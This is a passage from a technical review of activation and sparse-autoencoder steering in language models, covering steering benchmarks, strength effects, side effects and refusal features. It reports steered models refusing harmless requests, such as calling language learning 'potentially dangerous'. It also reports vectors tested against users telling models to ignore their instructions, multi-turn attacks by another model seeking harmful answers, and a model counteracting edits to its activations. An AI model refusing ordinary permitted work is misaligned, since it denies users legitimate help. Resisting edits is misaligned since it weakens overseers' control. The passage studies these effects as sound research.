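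For the difference in means, nearly all of the drop in score comes between levels 2 and 3, although Xu and colleagues conclude that steering degrades systematically as targets become more specific. Between levels 1 and 2, the method's score fell slightly in Gemma, stayed the same in Qwen and rose in Llama. At level 3, it did little better than no steering in all three models. For 18 of Gemma's 24 level 3 concepts, the search for the best strength returned 1, the lowest value it returned for any concept. Presumably no strength produced the required words often enough to justify the damage to the rest of the response.

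The raw scores also exaggerate how much RePS loses between levels 1 and 3. Many ordinary responses are somewhat enthusiastic, but hardly any contain "hooray", so the unsteered model starts much lower at level 3. Compared with no steering, RePS raised Gemma's score by 1.83 at level 1 and by 1.85 at level 3. In Qwen and Llama, the gain at level 3 was roughly half the gain at level 1.

SteerEval did not test SAE features, so its results apply to feature steering only by analogy. The analogy is close in one respect, because adding a feature's direction is the same kind of edit as adding any of the vectors SteerEval tested.

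### Training the vector on its effects

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). In its simplest form, RePS adds a multiple of a single learned vector to the activations. It differs from the difference-in-means method in how it finds that vector.

Let $x$ be a question, $y^c$ an answer with the concept and $y$ an ordinary answer. Training adds the vector at a randomly chosen strength and adjusts it to increase

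$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x, \text{vector added}) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x, \text{vector added}),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the concept answer much less likely than the ordinary one. This matters for targets like "hooray", which the model would almost never write unprompted. A second term does the reverse. It removes the vector's direction from the activation wherever the activation points along it, and trains the model to prefer the ordinary answer.

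RePS adjusts the vector based on its effect on the model's output, much as DAS adjusts its subspace. A difference in means is computed without testing that effect.

Wu and colleagues used AxBench's concepts to compare several ways of finding a vector. The table shows averages over the four Gemma 2 settings. The figures for prompting, the difference in means and SAE features come from the original benchmark.

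| Method | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Prompting | 0.89 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.72 |
| Vector trained to reproduce the concept answers | 0.65 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.19 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 |

BiPO, an earlier method, also learns from pairs of answers but discourages the steered model from moving far from the unsteered one. Wu and colleagues suspect this is why it fails at unusual behaviour, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They tuned every trained vector with 72 runs for each combination of method and objective, while SAE features and differences in means had no such tuning, so some of the gap may come from the extra search. Even so, the range from 0.16 to 0.72 is large for methods that all steer by adding a vector.

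RePS vectors can also suppress a behaviour. A prompt telling the model to avoid the concept normally worked better, but the vector worked better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. On 20 rules that a program could check, the vector scored 0.73 out of 2 in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.28 for an instruction at the start of the prompt. Users have no equally direct way to cancel a change to the activations.

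### An exact word without training

Even a difference in means can make a model use a particular word if the examples are suitable. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with versions that also asked the model to include a given word. They averaged the difference between the two versions' last-token activations over just twenty examples per word. Adding the resulting vector made Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B use the word noticeably more often, even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

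But the choice of examples matters. When Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from requests to *avoid* a word, adding them made the word more likely, because the vectors mostly represented the word itself. They could suppress the word by subtracting the vector built from requests to include it. Averaging also failed when the instruction called for a different closing sentence in each prompt, because one vector can't represent all of those sentences.

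Stolfo's vectors come from comparing a model that is about to follow an instruction with one that isn't. SteerEval's training answers differ by as little as one word. If the average runs over all the tokens of an answer, as in AxBench, the other words dilute the signal from that one. Stolfo's team also searched for a good layer and didn't limit themselves to rare words, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

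RePS and Stolfo's vectors suggest that some of the failure at level 3 comes from how researchers find the vector rather than from a limit on what adding a vector can do. At level 3 in Gemma, though, RePS still scored well below prompting, and its fluency rating averaged 3.0, against 3.7 for prompting. Training on the output may also have found a direction that makes "hooray" more likely, with no connection to enthusiasm. That would satisfy the benchmark, but it is a different kind of control from making a model enthusiastic in a particular way.

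### Is "hooray" a fair test?

Anyone can check whether an exact word appears in a text. The judge's concept ratings agreed with people's more closely at level 3 (a rank correlation of 0.96) than at level 1 (0.81). But level 3 differs from the other levels in more ways than specificity.

Its targets are deliberately rare, because the instructions for generating them specify features that are unlikely to appear unless requested. The test therefore combines specificity with rarity, whereas a common word would be equally specific but probably an easier target.

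A fixed vector is also badly suited to producing a word once. Suppose it gives "hooray" a 1% chance at each position in a 100-token response, independently of the rest. The response then has a 37% chance of not containing the word. Raising the chance to 3% per position reduces this to 5%, but the word then appears three times on average. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a real model's output depends on what it has already written. A prompt avoids the problem because it lets the model place the word where it fits.

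The rating scale is also a problem because it gives 2 for a passing mention and reserves 4 for a concept that dominates the text. A response that says "hooray" once fully meets the level 3 requirement, yet the judge could reasonably rate it 2.

Fine control over meaning doesn't require control over exact words. Someone who wants a model to change a city's country but not its continent needs a fine distinction, but doesn't care how the model phrases the answer. Level 2 is closer to this kind of control, and the vectors still worked at that level. A fairer test would narrow the target's meaning while keeping its frequency roughly constant, for example by going from enthusiasm in general to enthusiasm about a plan but not its deadline.

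A finer edit does not remove the need for such a test. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only selected coordinates of an activation, arguing that shifting all of them mixes helpful and harmful effects. It reports better steering with far fewer changes, but it uses "fine-grained" to describe the edit rather than the resulting behaviour.

### SAE features and exact requirements

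He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the SAE experiment closest to level 3. In *SAIF*, they used features to make models follow instructions to include a keyword such as "Sunday", summarize a text or translate it. They phrased each instruction six ways, some in other languages, and looked for features that became active when the instruction was present. They then added the 15 most responsive features together, each at its average natural strength.

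He and colleagues used a group of features because they expected a single feature to represent too little of an instruction. For translation into French, the most relevant features responded to words like "translate" and "French", while some lower-ranked features had no obvious connection to the task. Their scoring separates responses that follow an instruction completely from those that follow it only in part. The strict score was 23% and the loose score 64% when the instruction came after the text in the examples, compared with 14% and 47% when it came before. Steering therefore often moved the model towards the task without making it meet the exact requirement.

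An SAE feature can sometimes enforce an exact rule, as Xie's features for lowercase text did more than 90% of the time. But lowercase applies to every token, so constant steering is much better suited to it than to making a word appear once.

None of these experiments tests the same target at levels ranging from a general attitude to an exact word, so we don't know whether steering with SAE features would get worse at level 3, as steering with the difference in means did. It might even improve, because many features respond to individual words, and features with high output scores make particular tokens more likely. A dictionary could therefore have a good feature for "hooray" but spread enthusiasm over dozens of features. Testing SteerEval's concepts with features chosen by output score would settle this.

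### The same vector on different inputs

Average scores can hide large differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were among the first to measure these differences, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B with contrastive activation addition, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and personalities.

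For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one, and measured how fast the difference grew with steering strength. The vector works as intended on a question if this slope is positive, and does the opposite if it is negative. If the slope is 2 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average is 0.5, so the vector looks weakly effective even though it has the opposite effect on half the questions. Several datasets came close to this, with almost half of the inputs moving the wrong way.

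Some of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour. The vectors often worked better when the wanted answer had one label, A or B, than when it had the other, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. Each behaviour was similarly steerable in the two models, so steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

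Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of unreliable steering in the training activations of Llama 2 7B on 36 such datasets. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences averaged into the steering vector pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when activations for wanted and unwanted answers were well separated along that vector.

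A small example shows the first of these. Suppose three training examples give the differences $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Their average is $(\tfrac{1}{3},0)$, which pushes in the right direction for the first two examples and the wrong direction for the third.

Changing the wording of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven types of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple an approximation for some behaviours.

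### When the direction depends on the question

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of effort to find. Rank-1 steering adds multiples of one vector. They studied 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors per layer.

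Two difference vectors can disagree because the prompts differ or because the questions do. To separate these causes, Robertson and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between differences that share a question, $\gamma$, and between all differences, $A$. They call the ratio

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

concept granularity. It has nothing to do with SteerEval's levels. If $\gamma$ and $A$ are both 0.8, then $G$ is 1, and the concept has much the same direction whatever the question. If $\gamma$ is 0.8 but $A$ is 0.4, then $G$ is 2. The prompts agree on a direction for each question, but that direction changes from one question to the next, so a single average vector is a compromise.

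Concepts with a higher $G$ tended to have lower best steering scores ($r = -0.46$) and to need more trials to get within 5% of that best score ($r = 0.44$). Each correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The measure is useful as a warning because it requires no steering, but it can't predict whether steering will work for a particular concept. The evidence is also weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because the same 20 concepts appear in all three models.

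The correlation between $G$ and the best score complicates the claim that the main obstacle is the amount of searching required. If concepts with a high $G$ still steer less well after a long search, some of the difficulty probably comes from using one direction for every question.

The search does matter, however, because the best layer varied between concepts. Restricting the search to the 15 layers where the differences agreed most reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the average best score. But it noticeably lowered the best score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. SteerEval used one layer per model, so it may have made some concepts look harder to steer than they are, though nobody has checked whether this explains the collapse at level 3.

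An SAE feature also has a fixed direction, so steering with it should run into the same problem when a concept's direction changes with the question. This may partly explain the low stability scores that Duan found for features in Gemma and Llama. A dictionary with separate features for the concept in different kinds of question might avoid the problem, but steering would then require a rule for choosing among them on each input.

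## One feature at different strengths

Someone who has found a good direction still has to choose how strongly to apply it. Most of the experiments so far reported results only at the best strength found, which leaves open what happens at lower or higher strengths.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published an early systematic test of steering, *Evaluating feature steering*, in October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude. The researchers used 29 features from the same model's largest dictionary whose labels concerned social bias or politics, such as "gender bias awareness" and "pro-life, anti-abortion". They steered with each feature at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured damage with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and PubMedQA (medical research). They also used the BBQ benchmark to measure nine kinds of social bias, and a set of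 opinion questions about abortion and immigration.

Steering any of the 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the knowledge scores. Accuracy fell sharply outside this range, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot". The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for every feature.

In their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several sentences, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender feature at 5, it wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it rambled about getting more men into elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

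Even inside the sweet spot, a feature's label did not reliably predict its effects. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although one might expect a decrease. It also increased the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 percentage points more often, as expected from its label. But it also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 3.9. The changes in age bias and anti-immigration answers are the same kind of side effect that the selectivity scores measured for tense and sentiment.

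Prompts had similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to generally support abortion rights, it chose the anti-immigration answer 16% of the time, and when they told it to generally oppose abortion, it did so 51% of the time. The anti-abortion feature caused a smaller change, so the link between the two opinions probably comes from the model rather than from a badly separated feature. The effect didn't grow steadily with stronger wording either, since a prompt to *strongly* support abortion rights led to anti-immigration answers 41% of the time.

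A feature for multiple perspectives gave the most encouraging result. At a steering strength of 5, it reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering the model's accuracy on BBQ.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one old model, relies on multiple-choice questions with ten noisy samples each, and applies steering to the question tokens as well as the answer tokens. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues instead tuned a separate steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias and improved BBQ results by 12.8% on average. But the study's main warning about strength has held up. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar losses on general benchmarks from amplifying a refusal feature.

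### Why the useful range ends

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a theory of what happens as the strength grows. It covers differences in means in a simplified language model. Let $p_z$ be the unsteered probability that the next word is $z$. Let $M_z$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the word is after texts with the concept than after texts without it. Adding the steering vector at strength $\alpha$ then gives

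$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z\, e^{\alpha M_z}}{\sum_w p_w\, e^{\alpha M_w}} .$$

As steering gets stronger, a word's probability rises as long as its $M$ is above the average for the words the model is currently likely to write. But steering also raises that average, so one word after another ends up below it and starts to become less likely.

Suppose we steer towards joy and the model can write only three words: "the" ($M=0$, probability 90%), "happy" ($M=1$, 9%) and "ecstatic" ($M=2$, 1%). The probability of "happy" rises to 32% at a strength of about 2.25 and then falls. At a strength of 5, "happy" has a probability of 6% and "ecstatic" has 94%, so the output expresses joy more strongly than at lower strengths but is almost always the same word.

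The theory also explains why mild steering seems harmless. At small strengths, steering increases the loss in predicting ordinary text roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a tenth of the strength does about a hundredth of the damage. At very large strengths, almost nothing but the steering vector remains after the model's normalization step rescales activations to a standard size, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found all these patterns in eleven real models, although the theory makes the unrealistic assumption that each word belongs to exactly one concept.

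The best steering strength varies by concept, which is consistent with the theory. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used differences in means and linear probes to generate 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A language model judged whether the steering in each response was too weak, successful or too strong. Success rose with strength and then fell, but the location and width of the best range differed between concepts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the steering from too weak to too strong. The prompt also affected the results, though less than the concept did.

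Between 11% and 23% of the responses were successful, depending on the model and method. These averages include many strengths that had no chance of working, so a well-chosen strength should do better.

### A disclaimer feature that stops producing disclaimers

In the cases described so far, stronger steering produced more of the same concept until the text broke down. A feature can also do different things at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually check a feature's label at one typical strength and miss its effects at others.

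One of their features, from Qwen3-1.7B, was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it responded to phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", twelve times at each strength. Strength here means the length of the added vector. An average activation at this layer has a length of about 1,577.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
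|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Variety of vocabulary, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers that a standard detector flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Amplifying a disclaimer feature to +500 often made the model write in a contemplative voice instead of giving disclaimers, which is not what amplifying such a feature should do. The model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", and introspective words became about 25 times as common. At +1000, the answers mostly repeated phrases of this kind.

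The label may be part of the problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed two language models the four texts that activated the feature most and, without mentioning steering, asked for a description. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. From their description, one could have predicted the contemplative voice fairly well.

Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of obvious repetition, which also weakens this case. A Gemma 2 2B feature with a similar label gives better evidence. When the researchers asked Gemma about its interests, 97% of the unsteered answers contained a disclaimer and 6% spoke as a collective "we". At −200, 61% contained a disclaimer and every answer used "we", while the vocabulary stayed as varied as without steering. The label correctly predicts that turning the feature down reduces disclaimers, but it doesn't predict the "we". Most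 answers had both, so the "we" was more an addition to the disclaimers than a replacement for them.

A drop in the expected behaviour at high strength does not by itself show a change of this kind, because the output may simply have become incoherent. With another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary dropped from 51% at +500 to 1.4% at +1000, but 89% of the answers at +1000 were loops or strings of unrelated words.

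Nobody knows how common real switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed beforehand. The rule flagged one, but the output turned out to be repetitive nonsense. They don't conclude that switches are rare, because Qwen's text usually deteriorates before its style changes, and they did not repeat the screen on Gemma or Llama.

### Suppressing three features together

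The same study combined the disclaimer feature with two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". The three directions are nearly at right angles to one another. When the researchers added any one of them at −500, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. When they added all three at −500, some recipes kept their headings, but their content became misspelt words and invented codes, such as a level given as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

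Part of the explanation is that the sum of the three vectors is 1.91 times as long as each one, so it should be compared with other edits of about the same size.

| Edit | Length of added vector | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---:|---:|
| The three features together | 956 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other groups of three features | 943–964 | 0 of 360 |

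The random directions changed the length and angle of the activations by about as much as the three features did, but they produced placeholder text in only 0.25% of answers, compared with 9.7% for the three features. The 0.25% is an overestimate, since most of the six flagged answers were false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)". The other groups of features sometimes did more damage overall, but never of this kind. So the kind of damage depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

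The effect of combining the features is less certain. The philosophy feature alone produced one placeholder answer in 90, but with such small samples its true rate could be close to the group's. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one feature with an equally long vector broke 3 of 24 practical answers (12.5%), compared with 5 of 24 (20.8%) for three features. That difference could easily be due to chance.

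Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another but are jointly necessary for writing text with real content. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because setting a feature to zero removes it, while adding it at −500 pushes the activation far past that point. The researchers also chose these features because they were much stronger in answers to introspective questions than in recipes, so the model may hardly use them when writing a recipe. Clamping all three to zero would better test whether the model needs them.

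### Damage that standard detectors miss

The detector in these experiments, which is typical of steering research, flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or repeats a character 21 times in a row. It does not flag a text that keeps returning to the phrase "I ponder on the nature of".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Lists and recipes naturally repeat words, so the researchers compared each result with unsteered answers to the same prompts. They called an answer intact if it repeated no five-word phrase and at least 60% of its words were different.

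| Steering | Flagged by the detector | Relative variety | Intact |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, disclaimer feature at +500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen, the three features at +500, practical questions | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature at −200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Llama, AI-capabilities feature at +10, practical questions | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

The second of these four edits reduced variety to about a third, while the last two left it intact, yet all four look equally harmless when judged by the detector alone. The Llama result also shows that strong steering doesn't have to ruin the text. The feature's vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres, and most of those answers were still fluent.

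Measuring word variety can't replace the detector, because nonsense can contain many different words. One of the five other groups of Qwen features produced answers with 1.17 times the normal variety, but the detector flagged 54% of them.

Another common check measures how well the unsteered model predicts the steered text. It works badly because repetitive text is easier to predict than a coherent change of style. In the screen of 50 features, the flagged nonsense was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal text, whereas the contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising. A researcher who relied on this check would tend to keep the broken text and discard the interesting change. The intact criterion is also rough, because nobody has calibrated it against human judgements.

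### Steering on a budget

A steered model may lose ability even when its text stays fluent. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore began by setting an acceptable loss of ability. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, for a total of 56 cases. The steering vectors came from contrastive activation addition, not from an SAE.

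For each case, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping score losses on MMLU, a science test and a common-sense test within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Even a pessimistic estimate of the loss had to fall within the limit. If no strength qualified, Raj chose not to steer. Raj then tested the chosen strengths on new questions.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Still effective and within budget on new questions |
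|---|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Raj reports the first row as a survival rate of 37.5%, but it is only 16% of all 56 cases. On new questions, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour, but keeping the benchmark losses within bounds was harder. Some of the benchmark failures may be statistical noise, because a test of about 1,500 questions cannot always confirm that a harmless edit lowers the score by less than one point.

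Steered models that stayed within budget on three tests still did worse on others. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by 10.2 points on average. That test used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, rose by 6.6%.

The effects of steering also carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free text. In free text, sycophancy fell with negative steering and rose with positive steering, as intended, but hallucination rose slightly with both.

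### Recovery while the steering continues

A fixed strength doesn't guarantee a constant effect, even within one response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models practical questions while steering them with SAE features for unrelated subjects. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers amplified a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, but then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

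The researchers set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of responses, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better. The other four models, all smaller, managed this less than 1% of the time. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, where the steering was strong enough to push the answer off topic but not to prevent a coherent correction.

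It would be easy to take this as evidence that the model detects interference with its activations, but several controls suggest a simpler explanation for most of it:

- Without steering, none of 7,892 responses from the models contained a restart, so restarts are not just a habit of theirs.
- When the researchers gave the *unsteered* Llama model the beginning of an off-topic response to continue, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, comparable prompts led to restarts only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of them helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes a good recovery less likely.
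- Vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of SAE features gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on how the vector was made.

The model's ability to stay on topic afterwards is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues found that steered text scored 54.5 for relevance after a recovery, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length, and 8.7 with no such passage. They argue that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But they took these cases from responses in which the model had recovered, which favours the post-recovery score.

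Twenty-six features differed in activity between on-topic and off-topic answers. Clamping them to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features of similar activity did not reduce it. The 26 features probably contribute to recovery, though their labels form no clear pattern and most recoveries still happened when they were clamped.

The Llama 3.3 70B dictionary came from layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33, where recoveries were easier to observe, so the feature labels may be less accurate there. The result still matters for anyone who relies on steering, because the model can counteract useful edits as well as harmful ones. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised the recovery rate to 14.8%.

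### What a label and a strength predict

At moderate strength, a good label predicts the subject that a feature will add to the model's output. It doesn't reliably predict whether the output will favour or oppose something, as "gender bias awareness" showed, or what else will change. At high strengths, the output can lose even that subject and shift to another style or become repetitive.

A steering strength means little unless you know which model it was used in. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used strengths of +500 in Qwen, −200 in Gemma and +10 in Llama, each with a magnitude between 26% and 32% of the average activation's length in its model. Even at these similar relative strengths, the effects differed. The Qwen feature cut the variety of vocabulary by half, while the Gemma and Llama features left it almost unchanged.

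Fan and colleagues used short trials to predict whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. They trained a classifier on the model's activations over the first six tokens. For difference-in-means vectors, its average F1 was about 0.72 on concepts it had not seen in training. The classifier greatly reduces the computation needed to find a suitable strength, but it predicts only whether the response will be coherent and contain the concept. To find side effects such as a change in opinions on immigration, researchers still have to steer at several strengths in both directions and test the answers to unrelated questions.

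## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models still answer some of them and refuse some harmless ones. For example, the word "kill" can trigger a refusal of an ordinary programming question like "How can I kill a Python process?" Steering could help if it made a model better at separating the two kinds of request. SAEs have features that are active when a model refuses, but these features represent refusal rather than harm, so steering them affects how the model answers both harmful and harmless requests.

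Suppose a model computes a refusal score for each request and refuses if the score is above 0. An openly harmful request scores 3, a harmful one that is harder to recognise scores −1, the Python question scores −0.5 and a question about learning Spanish scores −4. Adding 1.5 to every score makes the model refuse the harmful request it had missed, but also the Python question. Any constant large enough to make the model refuse that harmful request also makes it refuse the Python question, which has a higher score. Adding more than 4 makes the model refuse the Spanish question too.

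*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that clamping refusal features made Gemma 2 9B refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions. One refusal described learning a language as "potentially dangerous". Clamping random features caused no refusals.

Clamping can also make the model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Unlike adding a fixed direction, it gives the feature the same value on every request. If later layers used that feature to detect harm, they now have to use other features.

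### One refusal, 52 candidate features

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tested refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. The paper used a TopK sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on layer 6 of the model's 32 layers.

The researchers found candidate features with a single prompt, which asked for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. They listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal, then clamped each one to 12 while the model answered 250 requests from WildGuard, a test set of safe and unsafe prompts. They chose the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

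The table shows its effects on the full test sets. XSTest includes safe requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the Python question. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe refused, WildGuard | Safe refused, WildGuard | Safe refused, XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
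| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

A feature found from a single refusal worked across many kinds of harm. In longer conversations where another model tried to obtain harmful answers, clamping the feature at 12 reduced the success rate of these attempts from 56% to 33%, though the safety instruction reduced it to 29%.

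But the clamp made the model refuse more often without making it better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. On WildGuard, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the clamp at 10 and 28 with the clamp at 12.

The way O'Brien and colleagues chose the feature made this worse. With the runner-up in their search clamped to the same value, 12, the model refused 79.1% of unsafe prompts and 19.5% of safe ones, a gap of about 60 points. They would have chosen the runner-up if they had ranked features by this gap, but clamping it still lowered the MMLU score by 11 points.

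Weaker edits had smaller side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 72.8% and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 6.9%. The MMLU score fell by 2.4 points, while the GSM8K score rose slightly. Clamping the feature to 3 cut the GSM8K score to 7%, so steering worked well only within a limited range of strengths, as it did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

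*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same one-example search to Qwen3 models, aiming to make them refuse every request, harmful or not. A refusal feature suits that aim much better than it suits selective refusal.

### Why knowledge scores fall on safe questions

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered Phi-3's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including subjects unrelated to harm, such as mathematics. The model also chose option C far more often than the others, although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters. With the clamp at 12, its accuracy was 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

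The SAE's lossy reconstruction does not explain the damage, because using the reconstruction without steering lowered the MMLU score by only 2.3 points and raised the GSM8K score.

Amplifying a feature unrelated to safety can also damage the model. The same search found a feature for Western philosophy, and amplifying it made the model name Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles and bring Kant into an answer about cancelling a phone subscription. This could lower benchmark scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature did.

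O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the refusal feature's existing value instead of fixing it. Multiplying it by 250 reduced the MMLU score to 43.7%, and multiplying it by 500 reduced the score to 1.8%, so far below guessing that the model must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. Multiplication would have changed nothing if the value were zero on safe text such as MMLU questions, so they conclude that the feature is present in safe text. However, they appear to have multiplied the value from before the SAE discards all but its 32 strongest features. That value could have come from a slight overlap with other directions, without the feature being active in the usual sense.

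They do not claim to know the mechanism. The most likely explanation is that the clamp changes the activation at every token, including the numbers in a sum and the letters of the answer options. About 25 later layers then process those changed activations.

### Fourteen behaviours and the same exam

Similar losses appear when the target behaviour is unrelated to refusal. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds SAE features that distinguish them and chooses a value for each feature.

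The researchers tested 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or misleading, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and explained their reasoning. They answered without any request for the behaviour, with a request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both the request and Auto Steer. GPT-4o mini rated each answer out of 5 for the behaviour and for coherence.

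| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did but lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. The scores support this, but keeping accuracy means little when the behaviour hardly changes, and prompting raised the behaviour rating by only 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one.

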